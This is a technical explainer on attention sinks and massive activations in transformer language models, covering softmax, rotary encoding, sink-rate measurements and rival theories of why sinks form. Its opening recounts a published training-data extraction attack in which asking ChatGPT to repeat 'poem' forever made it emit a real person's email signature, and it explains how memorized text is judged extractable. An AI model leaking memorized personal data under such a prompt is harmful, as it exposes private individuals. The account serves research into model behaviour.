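# Attention sinks and repeated-token divergence in transformer language models

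## How a transformer predicts the next token

An attention sink is a token, usually the first one in a text, that takes a large share of a language model's attention regardless of its meaning. Researchers have linked two odd failures to such tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, becomes incoherent when the opening tokens of a long text drop out of its cache, but stays fluent if just four of them remain. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then printed a person's email signature with contact details. Explaining either failure requires knowing how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language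 models, computes the next token.

### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might put 44% on "all" and 33% on "the". To write, the software picks one candidate, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the model has already written "poem" two hundred times, it predicts the next piece from text that includes all two hundred repetitions.

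A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, while the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy takes 27 tokens. Many models also use a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which is placed before every text. In training, however, developers string documents together and cut the result into chunks of equal length, so a chunk can begin mid-sentence without a BOS token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes this process. According to Xiao and colleagues, Llama 2's developers inserted the BOS token before cutting the text, so most chunks began with a more or less random token.

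Inside the model each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training, and passes up through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give the sizes: 512 numbers per hidden state in the original transformer of 2017, and 16,384 numbers and 126 layers in the largest Llama 3.1 model. Each layer changes the hidden state twice, and both changes are additions. Writing h for the hidden state:

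h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a large number that layer 2 writes into it is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its negative. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the hidden state with that token's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Norm stands for normalization, which rescales a copy of the hidden state to a standard size before attention or the MLP processes it. Llama models divide each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiply it by a learned factor. Suppose a hidden state had only four entries, 100, 1, 1 and 1. Their root mean square is about 50, so the division gives roughly 2, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, before the learned factor is applied. A single huge entry therefore makes the others close to zero in the copy, but the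 hidden state itself does not change.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer) processes each token separately with the same weights, so it can treat two tokens differently only if their hidden states differ. It consists of thousands of neurons. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how these neurons work in Llama 2. Each neuron takes two dot products with the normalized hidden state, passes one through a curved function and multiplies the result by the other to get its activation. It then scales its fixed output vector by that activation and adds it to the hidden state. This change is usually small, but the formula doesn't limit its size, so one neuron with a high activation and a long output vector can change a hidden state a great deal.

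### Attention

Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one token to another. The work falls to attention heads. A head multiplies each token's normalized hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens before it, and with its own key, to settle how much each of them should count. The values are what it then adds up. For current token i and earlier token j the score is

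sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. Without the division the scores could grow large enough to cause numerical trouble in training. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

and the head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values, aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ.

Each layer runs many heads in parallel, 8 in the original transformer and 128 in the largest Llama 3.1 model. Another learned matrix combines their outputs into a vector, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Different heads detect different patterns. For example, when the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it, which raises the probability that the same token will come next.

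The weights in a softmax sum to one because they share a denominator, which is the sum of all the numerators. No weight can be exactly zero, since the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Adding 5 to every score multiplies each numerator and the denominator by e⁵, which leaves the weights unchanged. A head therefore does not attend less when all its scores are low. Even if nothing in the text bears on the next word, the head must still distribute 100% of its attention among the tokens. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks to this constraint.

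Softmax gives high-scoring tokens a disproportionate share of the attention. If the first of ten keys scores 6 and the other nine score 0, the denominator is e⁶ + 9e⁰ ≈ 403.4 + 9 = 412.4. The first token gets 403.4/412.4, or about 97.8% of the attention, and each of the others gets 1/412.4, or about 0.24%. With ten equal scores, each token would get 10%.

The sums above run only up to token i because of how the model is trained. During training, the model processes a whole text at once and predicts each token from the ones before it. If it could attend to later tokens, it could simply copy the token it is meant to predict, so a causal mask sets the score of every later token to −∞, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

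The first token has nothing before it, so its softmax runs over a single score, and its weight on itself is exp(s)/exp(s) = 1 whatever the query and key are. Every head in every layer returns only the first token's own value to it. Gu and colleagues point out that its hidden state therefore depends only on its own embedding, as if the model had no attention. A BOS token at the front so has the same hidden states in every text. The first token is also the only one that every position can attend to. Positions in the first half of the text, for example, can't attend to a token halfway through.

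### Two ways of marking position

Only the mask in these formulas depends on a token's position. Word order matters, so models need an additional way to encode position, and there are several.

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned absolute position embeddings. Each model learns a vector for every position and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position before the first layer. The word "poem" therefore enters the first layer as a different vector at position 3 than at position 300.

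Rotary position encoding, which the Llama and Mistral models use, rotates every query and key in every layer by angles that grow with the token's position. It adds nothing to the embedding and does not rotate the values. In the dot product of a query and a key, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. "Poem" at position 3 and "poem" at position 300 therefore enter the first layer as the same vector, and each head there computes the same value for both. Position can change only the weights with which the head averages the values. In a model with learned absolute positions, the two values differ. A later argument about long runs of one repeated word depends on this difference between the encodings.

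### The cache, the sliding window and perplexity

The software runs the model once for each token it generates. At each step, the model uses the newest token's query with the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Those keys and values do not change as the text grows, because the mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes a query, a key and a value only for the newest token.

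The cache grows with the text, and so does the time each new token takes. Models also tend to do badly on texts longer than those they were trained on, which for Llama 2 means texts over 4,096 tokens. A sliding window is a simple method meant to address both problems. The software keeps the keys and values of only the latest tokens, say 1,024, and evicts the oldest whenever a new one comes in, so memory use and speed stay constant. One would expect this to lose little, because the evicted tokens are the farthest from the one the model has to predict. Their influence also doesn't disappear immediately, since the tokens that follow them computed their own keys and values while the evicted ones were still in the cache.

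To measure what eviction actually costs, researchers mostly use perplexity. They run the model over a real text, note the probability p that it gives to each correct next token, and compute

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/5, its perplexity is 5, and it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among five equally likely words. Perplexity uses the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a very low one raises it sharply. Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/50, for example, give a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give 1. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would give 32,000. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes comparisons between models with different vocabularies unreliable. This doesn't affect comparisons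 of one model with itself before and after a change to its cache.

### Pre-training, chat training and memorization

The matrices, embeddings and neuron weights all come from training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. This reduces the average of −log p, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin recount that an early GPT model, when told to translate "The small dog" into French, continued in English by writing that the dog crossed the road.

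Chat training follows pre-training and changes the same weights. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with suitable answers. They then give it pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred, and train it towards the preferred answer. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The software lays the text out as a dialogue, with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model produces its reply, still predicting one token at a time. This format affects attempts to find out what a model absorbed in pre-training. A base model will continue any string a user supplies, but a chat model, as Nasr and colleagues observe, begins its reply only after the marker and may decline to complete the string.

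Pre-training raises the probability of the sentences in the training data, for some passages so much that the model can reproduce them word for word. Nasr and colleagues count a training string as memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it verbatim. They call it discoverable if the model completes it when given the words that preceded it in the training data, a test that only someone with that data can run. They call it extractable if someone without the data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorize about 1% of their training data when prompted with about 50 tokens of context.

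Any fluent text shares short phrases with the web, so an overlap must reach a minimum length before it counts as copying. Nasr and colleagues set the minimum at 50 consecutive tokens. They had compared news articles with a large training set older than the articles and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, so they doubled that figure to be safe. This strict test can miss shorter copied passages, such as a real phone number in the middle of otherwise new text.

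## What an attention sink is and what it does for the model

Softmax forces every head to distribute all of its attention, and in many models most heads give a large part of it to the first token. Researchers need a rule for when a token counts as a sink to say how large that part is and how many heads do this.

### Measuring a sink

Gu and colleagues run a model on a text of n tokens. For each head they take the attention weight that every token gives to the first one, and average these weights:

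α = (a₁₁ + a₂₁ + … + aₙ₁) / n

If α is above 0.3, the head has a sink on the first token. The model's sink rate is the share of its heads, across all layers, that pass this threshold. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on at successive positions. Over 64 tokens, the length that Gu and colleagues use, these weights average 0.074, so the threshold is about four times that average.

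They measured the rate on ordinary text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and in the chat versions of the same models:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Chat version, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 98.85% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 88.34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 92.88% |
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | not measured |

In a random sequence the first token is no more informative than any other, so its meaning can't be what attracts the attention. The subject of the text hardly matters either, since the sink rate was about the same in all 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training text. Sinks come mostly from pre-training. Chat training changes the sink rate by less than one point in the Llama models, though by nine in Mistral 7B.

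The sink rate falls as texts get longer, and falls faster if the threshold is higher. Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold; they settled on 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not too sensitive to length. On texts of nine tokens or fewer, even a head that spreads its attention evenly would pass that threshold. Rates are therefore comparable only at the same length and threshold. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, set the threshold at 0.8 and found rates of 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. Because they used a different threshold, these figures don't mean that Llama 3.1 has weaker sinks than Llama 3.

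### Sinks, massive activations and outlier features

A sink is defined by the attention it receives, but papers often discuss it together with massive activations and outlier features, which are two kinds of unusually large values in the hidden states. If the hidden states at one layer are laid out as a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, a massive activation is a single cell with an enormous value, and an outlier feature is a column in which many tokens have large values.

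Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced at most four massive activations out of about 40,000, always in columns 1415 and 2533. Their values hardly vary with the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

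Under an earlier definition, a column is an outlier feature if it exceeds 6 in more than 6% of tokens and more than 25% of layers, on nearly every text. Llama 2 7B has 10 such columns and the 13B model has 25. None of these columns has massive activations.

Sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens, but either can occur without the other. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace the overlap to normalizing the hidden state before each attention or MLP step. By changing the normalization, they suppressed massive activations and kept the sinks. They also report that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text.

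### Why a small key attracts so much attention

Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, from the second layer on, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values have much smaller norms. A large key therefore doesn't explain why the first token receives so much attention.

The normalization step causes this by leaving only the massive entries far from zero. From one text to another, the normalized copy therefore points in almost the same direction, and each head's key matrix converts it into almost the same key. The key's length depends on the matrix and can be small.

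A score depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle θ between them:

q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

Suppose a query has length 15 and keys have 128 entries, so the head divides dot products by √128 ≈ 11.3. An ordinary key of length 15 with a cosine of −0.1 scores about −2. A sink key only a third as long, with a cosine of 0.6, scores about 4. The sink's lead of 6 was enough for 97.8% of the attention in the earlier example with ten keys. These numbers are invented, but Sun, Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models, where scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative and scores for the sink are slightly positive.

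The sink's short value vector matters as much as its well-aligned key. If 98% of a head's attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds very little to the hidden state.

### Where sinks sit and when they form

Some models have sinks beyond the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models into three groups by where the massive activations occur. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the first token. In Llama 2 7B, they also occur on the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2, they also occur on other punctuation and on words such as "and", "from" and "of". Mixtral 8x7B belongs to this third group, and in long inputs most of these tokens come early in the text. In the models whose attention the researchers plotted, including Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, attention concentrated on the same tokens as the massive activations. A sink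 rate computed for the first token alone misses these other sinks.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store large constants in the hidden state of the first token because every later token can attend to it, and in the hidden states of full stops and words like "of" because little meaning is lost when the constants overwhelm them. This is a conjecture, but training experiments support the part about the first token.

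Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, for 20,000 steps. The sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew, reaching a rate of 18.18% in the standard run. The large models in the table have far higher rates, but even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has sinks. Sinks seem to depend on the model having learned well. A lower learning rate delayed the sink and made it weaker, and with too little training data no sink formed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the rate to 41% when set to 0.5, but at 5.0 the model learned poorly and the sink disappeared.

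Changing the training texts also moved the sink. When the first two tokens of every training chunk were random, the sink settled on the second token (14.08%, against 1.98% for the first). When every chunk had the same fixed token in second or third place, the sink formed there. In another run, the model did not have to predict the first five tokens, and the sink appeared somewhere among them. Changing the position encoding did not move the sink, which formed on the first token in models with learned positions, rotary positions or no position encoding.

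In 120-million-parameter models trained by Barbero and colleagues, the role of the BOS token depended on how they used it in training. When they trained without a BOS token, the sink formed on whatever token came first, with a sink rate of 65%. When they trained with a BOS token at the front of every chunk, the sink rate was 91%, but it fell to 0.05% if they left the token out at test time. These models had learned to recognize the BOS token specifically, and their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 without it.

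Diffusion language models fill in a whole text over several rounds, and their tokens can attend in both directions, so the first position is no more visible than any other. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in these models that move between rounds and often occur on blanks or placeholder tokens.

### How the idea arose

Well before the term "attention sink" existed, researchers had noticed that attention collects on tokens with little meaning. Su and colleagues recount that in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, heads in the middle layers attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and heads in the last layers to full stops. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort showed that the separator's values are close to zero, and argued that the heads attending to it effectively do nothing.

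In July 2023 Evan Miller put the blame on the softmax formula in a blog post called "Attention Is Off By One". Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

The extra 1 works like an additional token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. If ten tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax still gives each of them 10%. Under Miller's formula, the ten weights add up to about 6%, so the head's output is close to zero. Su and colleagues report that, in a later test, this formula cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Xiao and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink" in September 2023 and suggested that models dump unneeded attention on the first token. Researchers have since tried to explain in several ways how this helps the model.

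### A way to add almost nothing

The simplest account is that a sink lets a head switch off. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) studies this in a transformer with one layer and one head, which is small enough to understand completely. Each training text began with a BOS token, followed by characters sampled according to how often one follows another in Shakespeare. However, after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one just before the trigger. The MLP learned to predict the ordinary characters, and the head learned to do the copying. The head attended to the previous character at a trigger and to the BOS token everywhere else. The BOS token had the shortest value vector of any token.

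Real models contain heads of this kind. Guo and colleagues found one in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in code from GitHub but to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the BOS token. In that head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token has the shortest.

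Guo and colleagues also explain why the value shrinks. Once a head sends unneeded attention to the BOS token, training shrinks that token's value to reduce the harm. The smaller value makes the token a better place for unneeded attention, so its attention weight rises further. They derived this loop for the small model and saw signs of it, including the shrinking value, during the training of OLMo 7B.

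A sink token's value vector is short but not zero, and what it adds may be useful. In the models that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the sink tokens together add nearly the same vector to a head's output for every token and every text, and later layers could depend on that vector. For models that process images as well as text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, sinks also adjust how much each head contributes and bias some heads towards nearby tokens.

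### A learned key bias

Gu and colleagues asked whether a model needs the sink's key, its value or both. They added learned parameters to their 60-million-parameter model to see whether the sink would move to them.

| Addition to the model | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| A learned token before every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
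| A learned key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| A learned key in each head, with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned value added to each head's output | none | 17.53% | 3.73 |

When Gu and colleagues added a key with a value of zero, the whole sink moved from the first token to that key. When they added a learned value without a key, the sink stayed on the first token. They conclude that the first token acts as a key bias, a fixed key that absorbs attention and need not contribute anything. When they fixed the added key's value at a vector of length 20 instead of zero, the sink returned to the first token, whose value the model was free to make small.

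They then tested sigmoid attention, which doesn't require the model to put its attention somewhere. It passes each score separately through a function that returns a number between 0 and 1, with no shared denominator, so all the weights can be close to zero at once. The sink rate fell to 0.44%, and the loss was slightly better at 3.70. (Because these weights don't sum to one, they divided them by their sum before computing the rate.) When they kept the sigmoid but restored the shared denominator, the sink returned at 30.24%. This comparison isolates the cause well because the two models differ only in whether the weights must sum to one. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the rate from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10, or about 3% in perplexity. They did not test larger models.

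Later attempts to supply the bias directly have had mixed results. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a learned sink parameter like the one in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The parameter absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final design omits the parameter. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested learned keys and values, which had worked as a remedy for massive activations in GPT-2, and found that their success depends on the model. An explicit bias can evidently replace the sink, but trained models do not always make full use of it. A fixed bias also does not explain sinks on full stops or on "of", whose positions change from text to text.

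### Protection against over-mixing

Over many layers, the averaging that attention performs can make the tokens' hidden states so alike that the model can no longer distinguish them. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down.

Their argument rests on an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's hidden state several layers later. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is a sum over all the routes the change can take through the layers, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. A route with two weights of 0.3 contributes 0.09. If a sink took 90% of the attention and the other weights shrank in proportion, to 0.03, the same route would contribute 0.0009. Routes through the sink add nothing when the sink is the first token, because that token attends only to itself and so changes to later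 tokens can't affect it.

Longer texts and deeper models offer more routes, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that both would have stronger sinks. They trained 120-million-parameter models on chunks of 128 to 2,048 tokens, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and common at the longer lengths. Sink rates also rise with size across the three Llama 3.1 models, which fits the prediction about deeper models. In another test, they gave Gemma 7B a text, changed one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the BOS token.

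The Gemma experiment is the weakest of these. Removing a BOS token that a model has learned to rely on may damage much more than its control over mixing, as the jump in loss in their own models suggests. The evidence on size conflicts with the results of Gu and colleagues, who compared models within five families and found that sinks grew with size only in Pythia. But Llama 2 already scores above 90% at their threshold of 0.3, which left little room for an increase.

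The result on text length is harder to dismiss. Gu and colleagues similarly found that no sinks formed when they restricted each token's attention to a small window. But over-mixing may not be the reason. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also find that the lengths of the training texts strongly affect sinks, and connect this with heads that specialize in nearby tokens, which have few distant tokens to ignore if trained only on short texts.

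### Catch, tag and release

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that some sinks carry information. They call the process "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish. A sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it. Its value vector, which on this account is not negligible, adds the same large component to each of their hidden states. The tagged tokens then continue to later layers, where heads can use the tag to pick them out as a group.

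They demonstrate the idea on a small task, averaging the numbers that come after a separator in a list. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends to it and receives its tag. The causal mask prevents the numbers before the separator from attending to it. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tagged numbers and ignores the rest, so the head outputs their average. In Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, they found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs for the tokens clustered by which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17.

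Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as necessary for such tasks, but their main theorem shows only that one set of weights solves the task with a sink. It doesn't rule out other weights that solve it without one. They also compared ways of compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its size. Two methods that destroyed some of the sinks did worse than one that preserved them, and the gap widened as the prompt included more worked examples. We would expect this if tags keep the examples apart, but compression also changes many other things in a model.

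### A proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for a task modelled on heads like the one for apostrophes. Each sequence has at least four tokens. The first is a BOS token with no content, and exactly one later token, at a random position, is the trigger. Each token is a vector of at least five numbers, three of which mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. In every token except BOS, the other numbers are random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution of bounded density. The model must output the average of all tokens after BOS up to and including the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

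The first theorem covers a model made up of a single softmax attention head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that, in every model with worst error at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ, every token other than the trigger puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on BOS. As the model approaches a perfect solution, the share of attention these tokens put on BOS approaches 100%.

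The proof is by contradiction. If a model gave some ordinary tokens noticeable weight at a position where the output must be zero, the values of those tokens would have to be close to zero. But the model uses the same values to compute the average at the trigger, so the content would be lost there. The BOS token is not part of the average, so only its value can be zero without affecting the result.

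For models with several attention layers, the theorem is much weaker. It guarantees a near-total sink in at least one layer and at one position, without specifying which. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found one head with almost no attention on BOS, while others had strong sinks. Ran-Milo also constructed a ReLU attention head that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to one.

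The theorems' relevance to language models depends on how closely what the models' heads do resembles the task. The theorems cover models made only of attention, and require the output to be almost exactly zero in the worst case. In a full transformer, a small unwanted output may do no harm, or another component could cancel it. The theorems are therefore compatible with the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that language models can do without sinks and perform just as well.

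### Which accounts fit together

Three of these accounts describe the same thing at different levels. A sink switches a head off, it does this through a fixed key with a negligible value, and the proof shows that for one type of task, softmax attention has no other way to do it. The over-mixing account is compatible with all three, since it gives a reason a deep network would benefit from having many heads switched off.

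Catch, tag and release differs from the earlier accounts because a tag requires a value large enough for later layers to detect. A sink therefore can't deliver a tag in a head where its value is negligible. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by accepting the earlier accounts for the first token and applying their own to sinks that appear later in a text. This seems reasonable for Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which have both kinds of sink, but their evidence from real models comes mainly from Phi-3 Medium.

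Changing the sink's value while keeping its key fixed would directly test what the sink does. If the sink only switches a head off, setting the value to zero should change almost nothing. If it supplies a useful constant, setting the value to zero should do harm, but replacing it with its average over many texts should work as well as the original. If later sinks carry tags, swapping the values of two of them should make later heads confuse the two tagged groups of tokens.

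The idea that sinks limit over-mixing is harder to separate from the idea that they simply let a head switch off, because both predict that sinks vanish once a head can output zero by other means, as they did under sigmoid attention. But only the first predicts that adding layers should strengthen sinks even when the task doesn't require heads to be inactive more often. One way to test this would be to train models of different depths on the copying task of Guo and colleagues.

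## How the first token becomes a sink

Since almost any token can become a sink if it comes first, a model must be able to identify the first token. GPT-2 can do this easily because the first position has its own learned vector. Llama and Mistral models have no such vector, and with rotary encoding an attention score depends on position only through the distance between two tokens, so nothing in the embeddings or the scores marks a token as the first. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training.

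### How the causal mask reveals position

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point to the denominator of the softmax. Suppose the score between tokens i and j is some function f of their distance. The attention weight is then

aᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / (exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i − 1)))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has i terms, one for each token the mask leaves visible. If all scores are equal, the first token gives itself 100% of its attention, the second 50%, and the third 33%. The 100th gives itself 1% and the 101st 0.99%. The mask therefore provides a strong signal of position at the start of a text and almost none later. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position helps to predict attention once distance is known. The effect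 was largest in the first five positions and about a quarter as large in the next seven.

At the first token, every attention head returns only that token's own value vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the whole attention step therefore reduces to multiplying the token's normalized hidden state by the same fixed matrix in every text. Later tokens usually receive a mixture of value vectors, in proportions that differ between heads and texts.

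### What mixing does to an attention output

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) describes a circuit in the first two layers that turns this difference into a sink. Attention gives the first token an unmixed output, which the MLPs detect and amplify. By the end of the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first token has a hidden state with a very large norm that points in almost the same direction whatever the token is, even without a BOS token.

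To estimate how much an unmixed output stands out, they assume that all value vectors have length 1 and lie on a cone around a common axis u:

vⱼ = αu + √(1 − α²) sⱼ

Here α is the cosine of the angle between a value and the axis, and sⱼ is a random unit vector perpendicular to the axis. Two different values have only their axis components in common, so their expected dot product is α². If a token attends to the tokens up to its own position with weights p₁, p₂, …, pᵢ, the expected squared length of its attention output is

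α² + (1 − α²)(p₁² + p₂² + … + pᵢ²)

With α = 0.5, a token that attends only to itself gets a squared length of 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. For a token that attends evenly to ten tokens, the squared weights add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. The lengths are therefore 1 and about 0.57. The second is shorter because averaging preserves the part along the axis but largely cancels the random parts.

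Peng and colleagues then measured the actual lengths in the first layer of three models, without a BOS token:

| Position | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 17 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 33 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 65 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

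The lengths decrease in the predicted order, but less steeply than in the worked example, partly because real heads attend unevenly. The lengths for the first and second tokens are nearly equal, at 1.04 and 1.03 in the smallest model. This small difference would make it hard for early MLPs to separate the two tokens by length alone, yet the sink forms on the first token and not the second.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) directly tested the effect of length in Llama 2 7B. Multiplying the attention output of token 10 by a constant produced no sink, but multiplying only its departure from the average value vector made the token a dominant sink. The cone model can accommodate this result because an unmixed output points further from the axis than a mixed one. In the example with α = 0.5, both outputs have a component of 0.5 along the axis, but the random part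 has a length of 0.87 in the unmixed output and only 0.27 in the mixed one. Multiplying the departure likewise turns the output away from the axis, whereas multiplying the whole output leaves its direction unchanged.

The cone model doesn't explain why almost every token develops the same massive activations when it comes first, because the model's random part points in a different direction for each token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that the fixed matrix steers the first token's hidden state towards one direction that an early MLP responds to. Peng and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, first tokens already cluster inside the first layer's MLP once the output of a single attention head is subtracted. Neither paper explains how training produces such a matrix.

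Li and colleagues trained 152-million-parameter models that rescale each head's output to a standard size before combining the heads. This suppressed the sink and lowered the validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74. The rescaling equalizes the lengths of the outputs and largely preserves their directions, so the result is hard to reconcile with their finding that length alone doesn't create a sink. Perhaps a difference in length helps the circuit form during training but isn't enough to trigger it afterwards.

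### From a small difference to a massive activation

In Llama 2 7B, the amplification happens in the second layer's MLP. Li and colleagues identified neuron 7890 there as a sink neuron, which writes the very large values that turn a token into a sink. Its two sets of input weights are unusually large, and only the first token's normalized hidden state aligns well with them. The neuron's output vector is close to zero in most columns but large in a few, such as column 2533, one of the two where this model has its massive activations.

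Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the values become so large. In such a neuron, the two sets of input weights point in almost the same direction, s. For a well-aligned token, the activation function barely changes its input, so the neuron's activation is roughly proportional to (s · h)², where h is the normalized hidden state, and doubling the dot product quadruples the activation. The affected columns all respond to the same direction, so they rise together in nearly fixed ratios. The next layers add hundreds or thousands of times less to these columns, so the values persist until the MLP of layer 31, the second to last, adds their negative.

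After normalization these columns dominate. Li and colleagues found that column 2533 of the first token's normalized vector was 263 times as large as the average entry at the input to the third layer's attention. The first token's key therefore hardly varies, and whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared heads with and without sinks and found that, in heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to other keys. Keys also need enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. In 7-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch, reducing the keys from 128 entries to 8 cut the sink rate from 46.0% to 4.1%.

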